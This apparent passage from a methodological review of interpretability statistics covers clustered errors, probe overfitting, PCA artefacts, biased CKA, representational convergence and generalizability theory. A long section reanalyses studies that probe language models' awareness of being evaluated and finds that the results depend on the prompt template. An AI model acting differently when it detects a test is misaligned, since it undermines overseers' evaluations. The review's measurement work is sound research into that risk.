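SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 if the answer to item i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. When the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the resulting standard error grows.

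If questions come in groups of equal size m and scores within a group correlate at ρ, accounting for the grouping multiplies the variance of the mean score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ on average. If the 24 questions covered eight countries with three questions each, and ρ were 0.5, the variance would double, and the study would be about as precise as one with 12 independent questions.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio in the column before it.

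| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages of text | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages of text | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages | 1.88 | about 700 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP but measures the average score as precisely as if it had nearly three times as many. Question sets for truth probes also often contain groups of related questions, because researchers negate a fact, translate it or put the same few names into several sentence patterns.

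The clustered formula is also unreliable when there are few items. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate worked at every sample size.

Groups also affect the choice of held-out items. If "Lima is in Peru" is in the training data and "Lima is not in Peru" is in the test data, the test statement is hardly new. Holding out whole countries would avoid this.

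Asking each question several times can partly substitute for asking more questions. Activations for a fixed text are the same each time, so repetition adds nothing to a study of true and false statements. In studies of deception, however, the model often writes a reply, which can change between attempts. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one reply per question, taking four halves the variance of the average score, while asking four times as many questions would quarter it. Even unlimited replies would leave a third of the variance, which comes from the choice of questions.

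### Fitting random labels

If three points on a sheet of paper do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate two labels however they are assigned to the points. This fails with four points, because no straight line can separate the labels on the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners do not.

In d dimensions, the guarantee holds for up to d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). A linear probe has d + 1 adjustable parameters, d weights and one constant. Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 for each point gives one linear equation per point. With d + 1 points in general position, these equations have a solution for any set of labels.

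A layer with 4,096 numbers can separate up to 4,097 items by any labels, including random ones. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, perfect separation of random labels is still practically certain with 6,000 items and has an even chance with 8,194. Perfect accuracy on the training items can therefore be uninformative even in a study with thousands of statements.

Real activations use fewer dimensions than this. Ying and colleagues found appreciable variation along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. That is still more than enough for the geography study, because its 24 items need only 23.

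Simple methods have this problem too. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and we get a direction by subtracting the average of twelve "no" items from the average of twelve "yes" items. Each item contributes a twelfth of its own class average, so its dot product with the direction includes a twelfth of its own squared length (about 4,096/12, or 341), with a minus sign for "no" items. The dot products are therefore around +341 for "yes" items and −341 for "no" items, with a standard deviation of only about 27 in each group. For new items from the same noise, they are around zero whatever the label.

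The geography study avoids this mistake by scoring each question with a direction computed from the other 23. However, trying every layer and reporting the best held-out score could bring the problem back. If 32 layers contained only independent noise, the best of their AUROCs, each based on 24 new items, would average about 0.75. The inflation would be smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. The study used the middle layer, chosen in advance, so its score is not inflated in this way.

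### Clusters and arcs in a plot

Papers on truth directions often include a plot in which true and false statements form two clouds. Researchers usually reduce the thousands of dimensions to two with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first two directions become the axes. *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis* (2024) examines how often such components match the real sources of variation, and treats this as an open question for each use of the method.

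Random points in 4,096 dimensions don't form clusters. Any two of 24 such points are about 90 units apart, give or take 1. A two-dimensional plot can't preserve these nearly equal distances, so some points land close together and others far apart. The first two principal components contain only about a tenth of the variation, so two neighbours on the plot may be as far apart in the full space as any other pair. If the researchers use the labels to choose an axis, as with the difference of means, then by the calculation above even noise will form two separate clouds.

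Arcs and waves can also be artefacts. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes work by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", wave patterns that PCA can show in data that contains no oscillations. They can arise from noise, from small shifts between observations, or from smooth change along a scale such as time. If a researcher plots activations for the numbers 1 to 24, and nearby numbers have similar activations, the first component may follow half a wave, cos(πt), and the second a full wave, cos(2πt), where t runs from 0 to 1 across the numbers. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the points lie on a parabola. This arc shows that neighbouring numbers have similar activations, but it doesn't establish that the model represents numbers along a curved line.

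A permutation check can test the clouds. Researchers shuffle the labels among the items, repeat every step that used the labels, and measure how well the classes separate. They do this K times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the standard formula for the resulting p-value in a similar test:

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

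If 9 of 200 label shuffles separate the classes at least as well as the real labels do, p is 10/201, or about 0.05. If the researchers picked the best plot from several layers, they have to repeat that selection for each shuffle.

Shuffling the labels doesn't test an arc, because PCA doesn't use the labels. To test whether plain noise could produce the arc, researchers can shuffle each column of activations separately and run PCA again. But this also destroys any smooth order in the data, so an arc that comes from smoothness alone would still pass. To test for that, they would need to compare the arc with results from artificial data that change just as smoothly but are otherwise random.

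### When noise looks like agreement

Plots of two models may look alike, but researchers usually want a number for the similarity. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which avoids the problem that each model has its own coordinates. Researchers give both models the same n items. For each model, they make a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of items. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives a short form:

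CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y contain the first and second models' activations, with one row per item and one column per dimension. Researchers first subtract each column's average. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations leaves CKA unchanged, and a value of 1 means that X and Y match up to rotation and rescaling.

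With few items, CKA is close to 1 even for two sets of unrelated noise. If the noise has variance 1 in d dimensions, an item's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot product with another item is typically about √d in size. For 4,096 dimensions these are 4,096 and 64. Both tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and their cosine is high. The diagonals contribute about nd² to the dot product of the two tables. Each table's squared length is about nd² + n²d, so

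CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a slightly finer approximation that also covers models of different widths. For two models with 4,096 dimensions, it gives these values for pure noise:

| Items | CKA of unrelated noise |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
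| 1,024 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real activations vary strongly along fewer dimensions, which lowers the CKA expected from noise. If the variation were spread equally over 100 dimensions, that baseline would be about 0.09 with 1,024 items. With 24 items it would still be 0.80, so a high CKA between two models in the geography study would be almost no evidence that their representations are similar.

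Since the diagonal causes the problem, the remedy is to leave it out. The debiased version replaces each of the three squared quantities in CKA with an estimate that ignores an item's dot product with itself. If K and L are the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, the estimate is

[tr(KL) + (ΣK · ΣL) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀKL1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Here tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries, ΣK and ΣL are the sums of all entries in each table, and 1ᵀKL1 is the sum of all entries in the matrix product KL. The second and third terms centre the tables. Debiased CKA can be negative, and it averages about zero for unrelated data.

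Murphy and colleagues used both versions of CKA to compare two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at photographs. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs hardly changed ordinary CKA, but the debiased version fell to zero. With the correct order restored, the debiased version showed a small similarity for brain scans (fMRI) and none for magnetic recordings (MEG), although ordinary CKA had made both look similar to the networks.

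Debiasing corrects CKA's average, but individual estimates still vary. For high-dimensional noise and 24 items, the standard deviation of debiased CKA is about 0.06, so a small positive value could easily be due to chance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known universal claim about similarity between models, that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reads this as a claim about any method of learning representations. But Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and report that fields such as robotics do not yet show the same convergence.

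The paper's main test comparing images with text used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to a language model. If six of those ten captions belong to six of those ten images, the image scores 0.6. The paper averaged these scores over all the images for every pair of layers, and kept the highest average.

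Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment. The trend also depended on averaging the activations over all the tokens of a caption, and using the last token alone gave no strong signal.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected for two sources of inflation. The first, shown in the table above, is that wider models get a higher CKA even on noise. For a vision model with 768 dimensions and 1,024 items of noise, the formula from Murphy and colleagues gives a CKA of 0.46 with a language model of 1,024 dimensions and 0.62 with one of 8,192. More capable models tend to be wider, so their CKA can rise without any convergence. The second source is the search for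 the best pair of layers, since deeper models offer more pairs.

To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images. They used the same shuffle for all layers and again kept the highest score. The level that only 5% of shuffles exceed, τ, becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.70 with τ = 0.60 into 0.25. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, a weaker claim they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The remaining CKA correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence for global convergence, though weaker than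 the uncalibrated scores suggested.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. The ten nearest of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but they may still not be very similar. A picture of a car may have another car as its neighbour simply because the collection contains nothing more similar. With millions of pictures, the two models can have different nearest neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

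They therefore enlarged the collection in which the models search for neighbours:

| Nearest neighbours compared | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Both scores for 15 million items are far above chance but far from full agreement. Pairs of models with the same kind of input scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection at every size, the agreement between images and text stayed stable. The models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

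With a million items and ten neighbours, better language models also no longer agreed more with the vision model. In the original setting, recent language models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not show the further rise in agreement expected from the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when Koepke and colleagues instead measured capability by common-sense questions or text prediction.

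In both papers, vision and language models agree on coarse categories well beyond chance, but the evidence that they share a representation in the full sense is weak. The extra items made the old score more precise and also allowed a test for a finer kind of agreement, which 1,024 items could not have revealed.

### More items of the same kind

If the true accuracy is about 90% and the questions are independent, about 140 questions are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and about 3,500 to within 1 point. A large sample also leaves enough questions to choose a layer on one part and test it on another, and it lowers the noise baseline of CKA.

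These gains soon level off if the new questions come from the same few groups. With eight countries and a correlation of 0.5 within each, 24 questions give as much information as 12 independent ones. Asking 800 questions about the same eight countries raises this to just under 16, the limit for any number of questions, so the researchers would do better to add countries.

Adding questions about more countries does not extend a finding beyond geography. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that similarity scores between image models change from one dataset to another, so even a precise score on one dataset does not show how similar two models are in general. The relative similarity of model pairs was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets. A ranking of model pairs may therefore hold more widely than the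 scores themselves, at least for image models. Asking more questions under the same prompt template cannot show whether the scores or the ranking would hold under another template.

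## Why do more questions under one template not make models comparable?

Suppose the researchers in the geography study ask 2,400 independent questions instead of 24, and the probe's AUROC is 0.95 in one model and 0.90 in another. With that many questions, the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in choosing them. But both scores come from one template, and another template might reverse their order, so the gap doesn't show that the first model represents the right answer more clearly. Psychologists had the same problem sixty years ago, with words instead of templates.

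### Many people, few words

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) explain the problem in *Can We Count on LLMs?* with a hypothetical example from the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, published in 1964. Two researchers want to know whether people are better at handling nouns or verbs. Each draws a few nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. If one happens to draw easy nouns and the other easy verbs, both can get statistically significant results that contradict each other, even when nouns and verbs are equally easy on average. Testing more people makes each result more certain, but only for the words on that researcher's list.

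In 1973, Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect stays the same throughout the population of interest, while a random effect varies from case to case. The two researchers treated their choice of words as if any other choice would have given the same result.

A small calculation shows why more people don't help. Suppose n people all read the same m nouns, and a researcher wants the average reading time for nouns in general. Write P for the variance between people, S for the variance between nouns, and E for the remaining variance of single readings. The variance of the overall average is

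P/n + S/m + E/nm.

Let P = 1, S = 1 and E = 4, with eight nouns. The standard error is 0.45 with 20 people and still 0.36 with 200, because S/m stays at 0.125. If the researcher computes the standard error only from the differences between people, S/m drops out, and the standard errors become 0.27 and 0.09. The larger study is a little more precise, but this calculation understates its standard error by a factor of four, compared with 1.6 for the smaller study.

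In simulations, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that in extreme cases the usual tests can report a nonexistent difference at least ten times as often as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny raised the problem again for social psychology in 2012, and Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) extended the argument to brain imaging in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. Of 100 experiments they reviewed, 63 used several pictures, words or other stimuli and clearly meant to generalize beyond them. Westfall and colleagues knew of no such experiment that had treated both people and stimuli as random. When they reanalysed several datasets that way, they found that the usual test statistics were inflated by 50% to 200% in most of them.

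Their simulations match the calculation above. With moderate differences between stimuli, the corrected effect was 17% smaller than the one from the usual analysis for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but 67% smaller for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The usual analysis is correct if every participant sees different stimuli, because differences between stimuli then average out along with differences between participants.

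Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists make the same mistake with tasks and research sites. They model variation between people but seldom variation in anything else they generalize over. In a probe study, the questions correspond to the people and the templates to the words, because researchers collect hundreds of questions and put them all in the same template.

### Counting mangoes

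Ball and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-4 by asking it to count. They gave the model a list made up of two words and asked how often one of them appeared. In one wording the question came before the list, and in the other it came after. They also changed the words from "mango" and "peach" to "airedale" and "aspidistra", and made "mango" more common. Each percentage of correct answers below comes from 500 trials:

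| List length | Question first | List first | Question first, different words | Question first, 70% "mango" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

For lists of 20, the usual formula gives the score of 48.2% a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. Moving the question to the end raised the score by 28 points. The formula accounts only for the random choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues regard the margin it gives as a lower limit on the true one.

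Making "mango" more common lowered accuracy on lists of 10 and 20 but raised it on lists of 30. The effect of one choice can therefore depend on another, and no single correction for "mango" would work at every length. These experiments tested a model's answers on simple tasks that are hard for language models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to probes. But a margin of error for a probe's score also leaves out the effects of such choices if it allows only for the choice of items.

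### Dividing a score into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures how much each such choice matters. It calls a choice in the design, such as the template or the item, a facet. For a study of several models, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + template + item + model × template + model × item + template × item + residual.

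The model term is how far above or below the average a model would score if we tested it on all templates and items in the stated population. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, which are effects specific to a combination of factors.

Suppose model A scores 0.70 under one template and 0.60 under another. If model B scores 0.65 and 0.55, changing the template lowers both models' scores by 0.10, an effect of the template alone, and A stays ahead. If B instead scores 0.60 and 0.70, the two models have the same average, and which one is ahead depends on the template. All the variation in scores is then an interaction between model and template.

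Whatever affects every model equally drops out of a comparison between them. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on four variances, which the theory combines into the generalizability coefficient:

Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn).

- σ²m is the variance between models in their averages over all templates and items.
- σ²mw is the variance of the interaction between model and template (w stands for "wrapper", another word for template).
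- σ²mi is the variance of the interaction between model and item.
- σ²res is the remaining variance that affects comparisons between models.
- k is the number of templates, and n is the number of items under each template.

The coefficient is approximately the expected squared correlation between the models' scores in the study and their average scores over all templates and items. It runs from 0 to 1, and by convention 0.80 counts as good enough.

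Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 0.2 and 1, in the order of the list. With one template and 20 items,

Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.33.

With two items under each of ten templates, the study still has 20 prompts, but

Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.74.

If scores are normally distributed, these values mean that the study with one template has a 69% chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order, and the study with ten has an 83% chance. Guessing would give 50%. Even a million items under one template would leave the coefficient at 0.33, because σ²mw/k stays at 2. Nine templates with 20 items each would be enough to reach 0.80.

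In the calculation above, all ten templates use the same two items. If each template had its own two items, the study would cover 20 different items with the same number of questions, and the coefficient would rise slightly, to 0.79. This is the same remedy as giving every participant different stimuli.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Two studies of evaluation awareness used the same method to compare models of different sizes and found opposite trends. The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers start with about 200 short questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question has two lettered answers, one indicating evaluation and the other deployment. Researchers compute a direction from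 the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer, then test it on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of which represent tests and half ordinary use.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, did this with 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted the same as 0.7. They reported that the score rises with model size as a power law, and suggested using the law to forecast future models. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because the score cannot exceed 0.5. The fit is also not very close. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of size is 0.60, which leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained.

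*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families, some with more sizes than others. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 to 0.792 over the three smallest sizes, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion parameters, and then partly recovered. Across all 11 models, the best AUROC correlates at about −0.55 with the logarithm of model size.

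The two studies share no model in their main results, so the difference in models could explain their disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5, which did not follow their trend. They left it out because of its anomalous results, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training.

But Chaudhary and colleagues also had evidence that the template matters. They ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, which mark where the user's message begins and the model's turn starts. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two. They attributed this to the developers having optimized the default template, and used default templates throughout. Each model family has its own default, so comparing families this way also compares their chat templates.

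A blog post, *vocalized awareness gap*, reports a similar result for the Gemma 3 models. Adding an instruction to classify prompts as tests or deployment raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others. The post has no named author, so it is weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if the template's effect depended on the model.

### Thirty-six pairs of templates

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this interaction. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, which combine into 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël put the same task texts after both introductions, subtracted the average activations for ordinary use from those for evaluation, and tested the resulting direction on the same 400 items. The main results come from four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5,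 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Three of the pairs use the same evaluation text, which describes a supervised trial under the eye of an oversight team. They differ only in how they describe ordinary use:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
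| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the description of an agent would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one using only the private chat would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

Chance alone could produce a range this wide. With only four models, normally distributed noise makes every correlation between −1 and +1 equally likely, and 36 independent correlations would typically range from about −0.95 to +0.95. Almost any correlation would fall inside Noël's range, so it means little that those of Chaudhary and colleagues and of Manek both do.

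Noël recognizes that noise could produce opposite trends and offers a better test. If the trends came from the particular items, each template pair's trend should change when the items do. Noël split the 400 items into random halves 20 times and calculated the trends on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to 0.87 for the full set of items. The four models therefore have a stable pattern of scores on each template pair. It is less certain that this pattern is a trend with size, since four models can easily line up by size for some other reason.

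The directions also depended on the template. Two directions from the same template pair, computed on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, so they were still much more similar than unrelated directions in such a space would be. All the pairs shared 27% of the variance in the directions, while the evaluation text accounted for 40% and the ordinary-use text for 32%. Directions with a low cosine similarity can still rank items similarly, so the changes in scores are better evidence that the template matters.

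A direction computed from one task text had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction, because the task is the same in both classes and nearly cancels out. Adding tasks therefore makes the direction hardly any more accurate. Manek's questions vary in wording, and a direction computed from one of them had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, so adding questions does help estimate it more accurately.

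### How much of the score belongs to the model?

In Noël's analysis of variance for the four Qwen 2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and template was 13.4 times as large as that between model and item. A study with one template pair and one sample of items would have a coefficient Eρ² of 0.018 and, by the calculation used above, would put two of these models in the right order about 54% of the time.

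Unlimited items would raise the coefficient from 0.018 to 0.021. Unlimited templates with Noël's existing items would raise it to 0.54 but no higher, because models also differ in how they respond to particular items.

The ranking of the four models also varied widely across the 36 template pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.066, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Random rankings agree at least that well about 7% of the time.

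On these estimates, no number of templates could reach the conventional 0.80 without more items. Noël therefore also calculates how many templates would be enough if the models really differed as much as Manek's published scores suggest, and gets about nine template pairs. This assumption is charitable, since Manek's scores span 0.102 across the four models, while Noël's averages over all templates span 0.023. Manek's scores come from one template, so part of their spread probably comes from the interaction, and nine pairs may well be too few.

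The 36 pairs also provide less information than 36 independent templates would, because they reuse the same twelve texts. Eρ² for the full design comes out at 0.63 if an analysis ignores the reuse, but Noël took it into account and got 0.26. Groups of related questions cause the same kind of problem, and any study that builds many templates from a few parts will have it.

Published descriptions of the method also leave open exactly which layers to search, whether to leave out blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts and which characters should mark a new line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, using the wrong newline characters reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. Holding such details fixed makes scores within a study more comparable,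 but not scores from studies with different choices.

### How well does a meaningless direction do?

Averaging over templates makes a score more reliable but doesn't ensure that it measures evaluation awareness. Noël trained a text classifier on word counts from the 400 items, and it distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated tests, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. The test items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary-use items are real requests, so the two classes differ in format, a weakness Devbunova also found in other data.

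The classifier had the labels of these items during training and the probes did not, so one cannot compare the two scores directly. But the result shows that almost any direction related to the format of the text could do well on this test. Noël therefore measured how well a direction scores when it contains no information about evaluation. In the published method, each question gives two vectors, a for one answer and b for the other, and the direction is the average of a − b. The control gives each difference a random sign:

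d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

Everything else stays the same, including the search for the best layer. A real direction has to score higher than the average of such directions.

These directions score well above zero because multiple-choice questions and requests differ in so many ways that even a random direction separates them to some extent. In Noël's models, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. Choosing the best of 24 or more layers raises the score further, as does counting an AUROC below 0.5 as a success, which removes the cases that would have lowered the average.

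Noël compared the floor with Manek's published scores for four Qwen models. Manek's code can format the prompt in two ways and does not record which one produced the results, so Noël calculated a floor for each. Across the eight combinations of model and format, the floor was between 70% and 116% of the published score. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the floor for one model under one format and for two other models under the other format, so no model met that threshold under both.

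The 7-billion-parameter model had a published score of 0.190, below its floor of 0.220 or 0.203. Manek's claim that the score dips at this size therefore concerns a model on which the method scored no higher than a meaningless direction would. The test doesn't show that this model lacks a representation of being evaluated.

### What happens to the published claims?

Noël also reanalysed both studies using their released scores. Chaudhary and colleagues searched over layers for the best score, which favours deeper models. Correcting for this lowered the correlation between score and model size from +0.60 to +0.56. The choice of layer therefore doesn't explain the trend, and Noël concludes that the result survives.

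The trend has passed a fairly weak test. Noël did not repeat the study with other templates or calculate the floor from random signs, because both would have required running models with up to 70 billion parameters. The trend could still depend on the template, or reflect how well larger models separate multiple-choice questions from requests.

Manek's main claim was that the depth of the best layer changes with model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best layer was near the end of the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but among the first few layers of those with 14 and 32 billion. Gemma 2 showed a smaller shift in the same direction. Noël resampled the items and found that the best layer varied across 26% of the model's depth for the median model and 83% for the worst. Several layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the items can move the best layer a long way. Noël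 therefore calls the shift "not identified", meaning that the data cannot show whether it happened.

A spread of 26% alone would not explain a move from the last layers to the first, so this verdict may be too harsh for some of the models. Chaudhary and colleagues also found an early peak in the largest Qwen model, at layer 2. But they used the same questions and the same 400 items, so their agreement with Manek is not evidence that the early peak would appear in another setting.

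Manek suggests that larger models may represent being evaluated more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. But the peak is in the second layer, which is an odd place for an abstract property because activations there still depend heavily on individual tokens. Word counts alone separate these items almost perfectly, so vocabulary is at least as plausible an explanation.

Noël also tested the reason for leaving Qwen out of the scaling study, which was that small Qwen models might have scored too high because they had seen the benchmark. If so, they should score too high under any template. But they outscored the larger models under only 18 of the 36 template pairs and scored lower under the other 18. High scores in small models are therefore not good evidence of contamination, though contamination remains possible.

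Two of the released score files have their rows and columns swapped relative to the rest, and the sign of a published trend depends on how one reads them. Noël takes no position on which reading is correct and contacted both groups of authors. Neither group appears to have replied publicly by early October 2026.

### Do Noël's numbers apply to other models?

Noël's paper is a preprint by a single author, and its main figures come from four models in one family. The largest is about 15 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 260 times in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues. Eρ² depends on how much the models differ, so the same template effects would lower it less in a study of very different models, where σ²m is larger.

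For seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families under one template pair was 0.00002. It rose to 0.64 when Noël added three SmolLM2 models. These models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the new family differed from the others partly in being smaller. Noël rightly does not treat the higher figure as evidence of a better measurement, but the near-zero figure depends just as much on which models were included.

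The templates raise a similar concern, because Noël designed the twelve texts instead of sampling them from those that researchers use. They are whole paragraphs, some with pointed denials that anyone is grading the model, and they may vary more than typical templates do. If so, σ²mw would be too high for ordinary practice. It could also be too low, since all twelve are in English, come from one author and appear in the same place before the task.

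Noël repeated the experiment on two further families, with these results:

| Models | Sizes | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Model's share of variance | Eρ² with one template pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen 3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

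The coefficient for Qwen 2.5 differs slightly from the earlier 0.018 because Noël recalculated it by the same method as the others. In every family, the direction of the trend depended on the template pair, and the interaction between model and template was larger than the differences between models. But the coefficient for OLMo 2 is about 20 times that for Qwen 2.5. For OLMo 2, one template pair would put two models in the right order about two thirds of the time, and about ten pairs would raise the coefficient to 0.80.

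The new families also give some support to the claim that the score grows with size. For OLMo 2, 30 of the 36 pairs gave a positive correlation. For at least one template pair, the score rose steadily across the six Qwen 3 sizes, with a correlation of +0.999, which would almost never arise by chance. The pairs share texts, so they do not count as 36 separate confirmations, but the evidence does not justify treating the scaling trend as pure noise.

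Researchers still commonly use a single pair of templates. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) studied six models with 16 contrasting pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model is talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. The resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real requests in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and a control with random directions did not explain the result. This supports the claim that the two kinds of text are separable in each model under that wording, but it would not support a ranking of the models. In Nemotron, the middle layers separated the classes when Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, but were close to chance when they read only the last one.

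## Does altering the activations widen the claim?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so many researchers also change the activations and check whether the model's output changes. If it does, the activations affect the output rather than just correlating with it. But whether the finding extends to other templates and questions depends on which prompts the researchers used for the intervention.

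### Patching and steering on one prompt

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a word that appears earlier in a prompt to become more likely in a model's answer, even if it is the wrong answer. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The capital of China is". Adding "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before it makes "Tokyo" a more likely continuation, although the added sentence is true and has nothing to do with China.

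Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The margin is the logit of "Beijing" minus the logit of "Tokyo". Suppose it is 4 for the short prompt and 1 for the long one. Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a particular attention head contributes to this drop:

1. They run the short prompt and save the head's output at the final token.
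2. They run the long prompt and record the margin, which is 1.
3. They run the long prompt again, but replace the head's output at the final token with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered numbers.
4. They compare the two margins for the long prompt.

If the margin rises to 2.5, the patch has restored half of the 3 points lost. A cruder method, zero ablation, sets the head's output to zero.

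Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing an output. Researchers could average the activations at the final token over many short prompts, subtract the average over the matching long prompts, and call the difference v. As the model processes a new long prompt, they could then add αv to the activations at one layer, where α sets the strength. If the margin rises with α, adding v influences the choice between the two cities.

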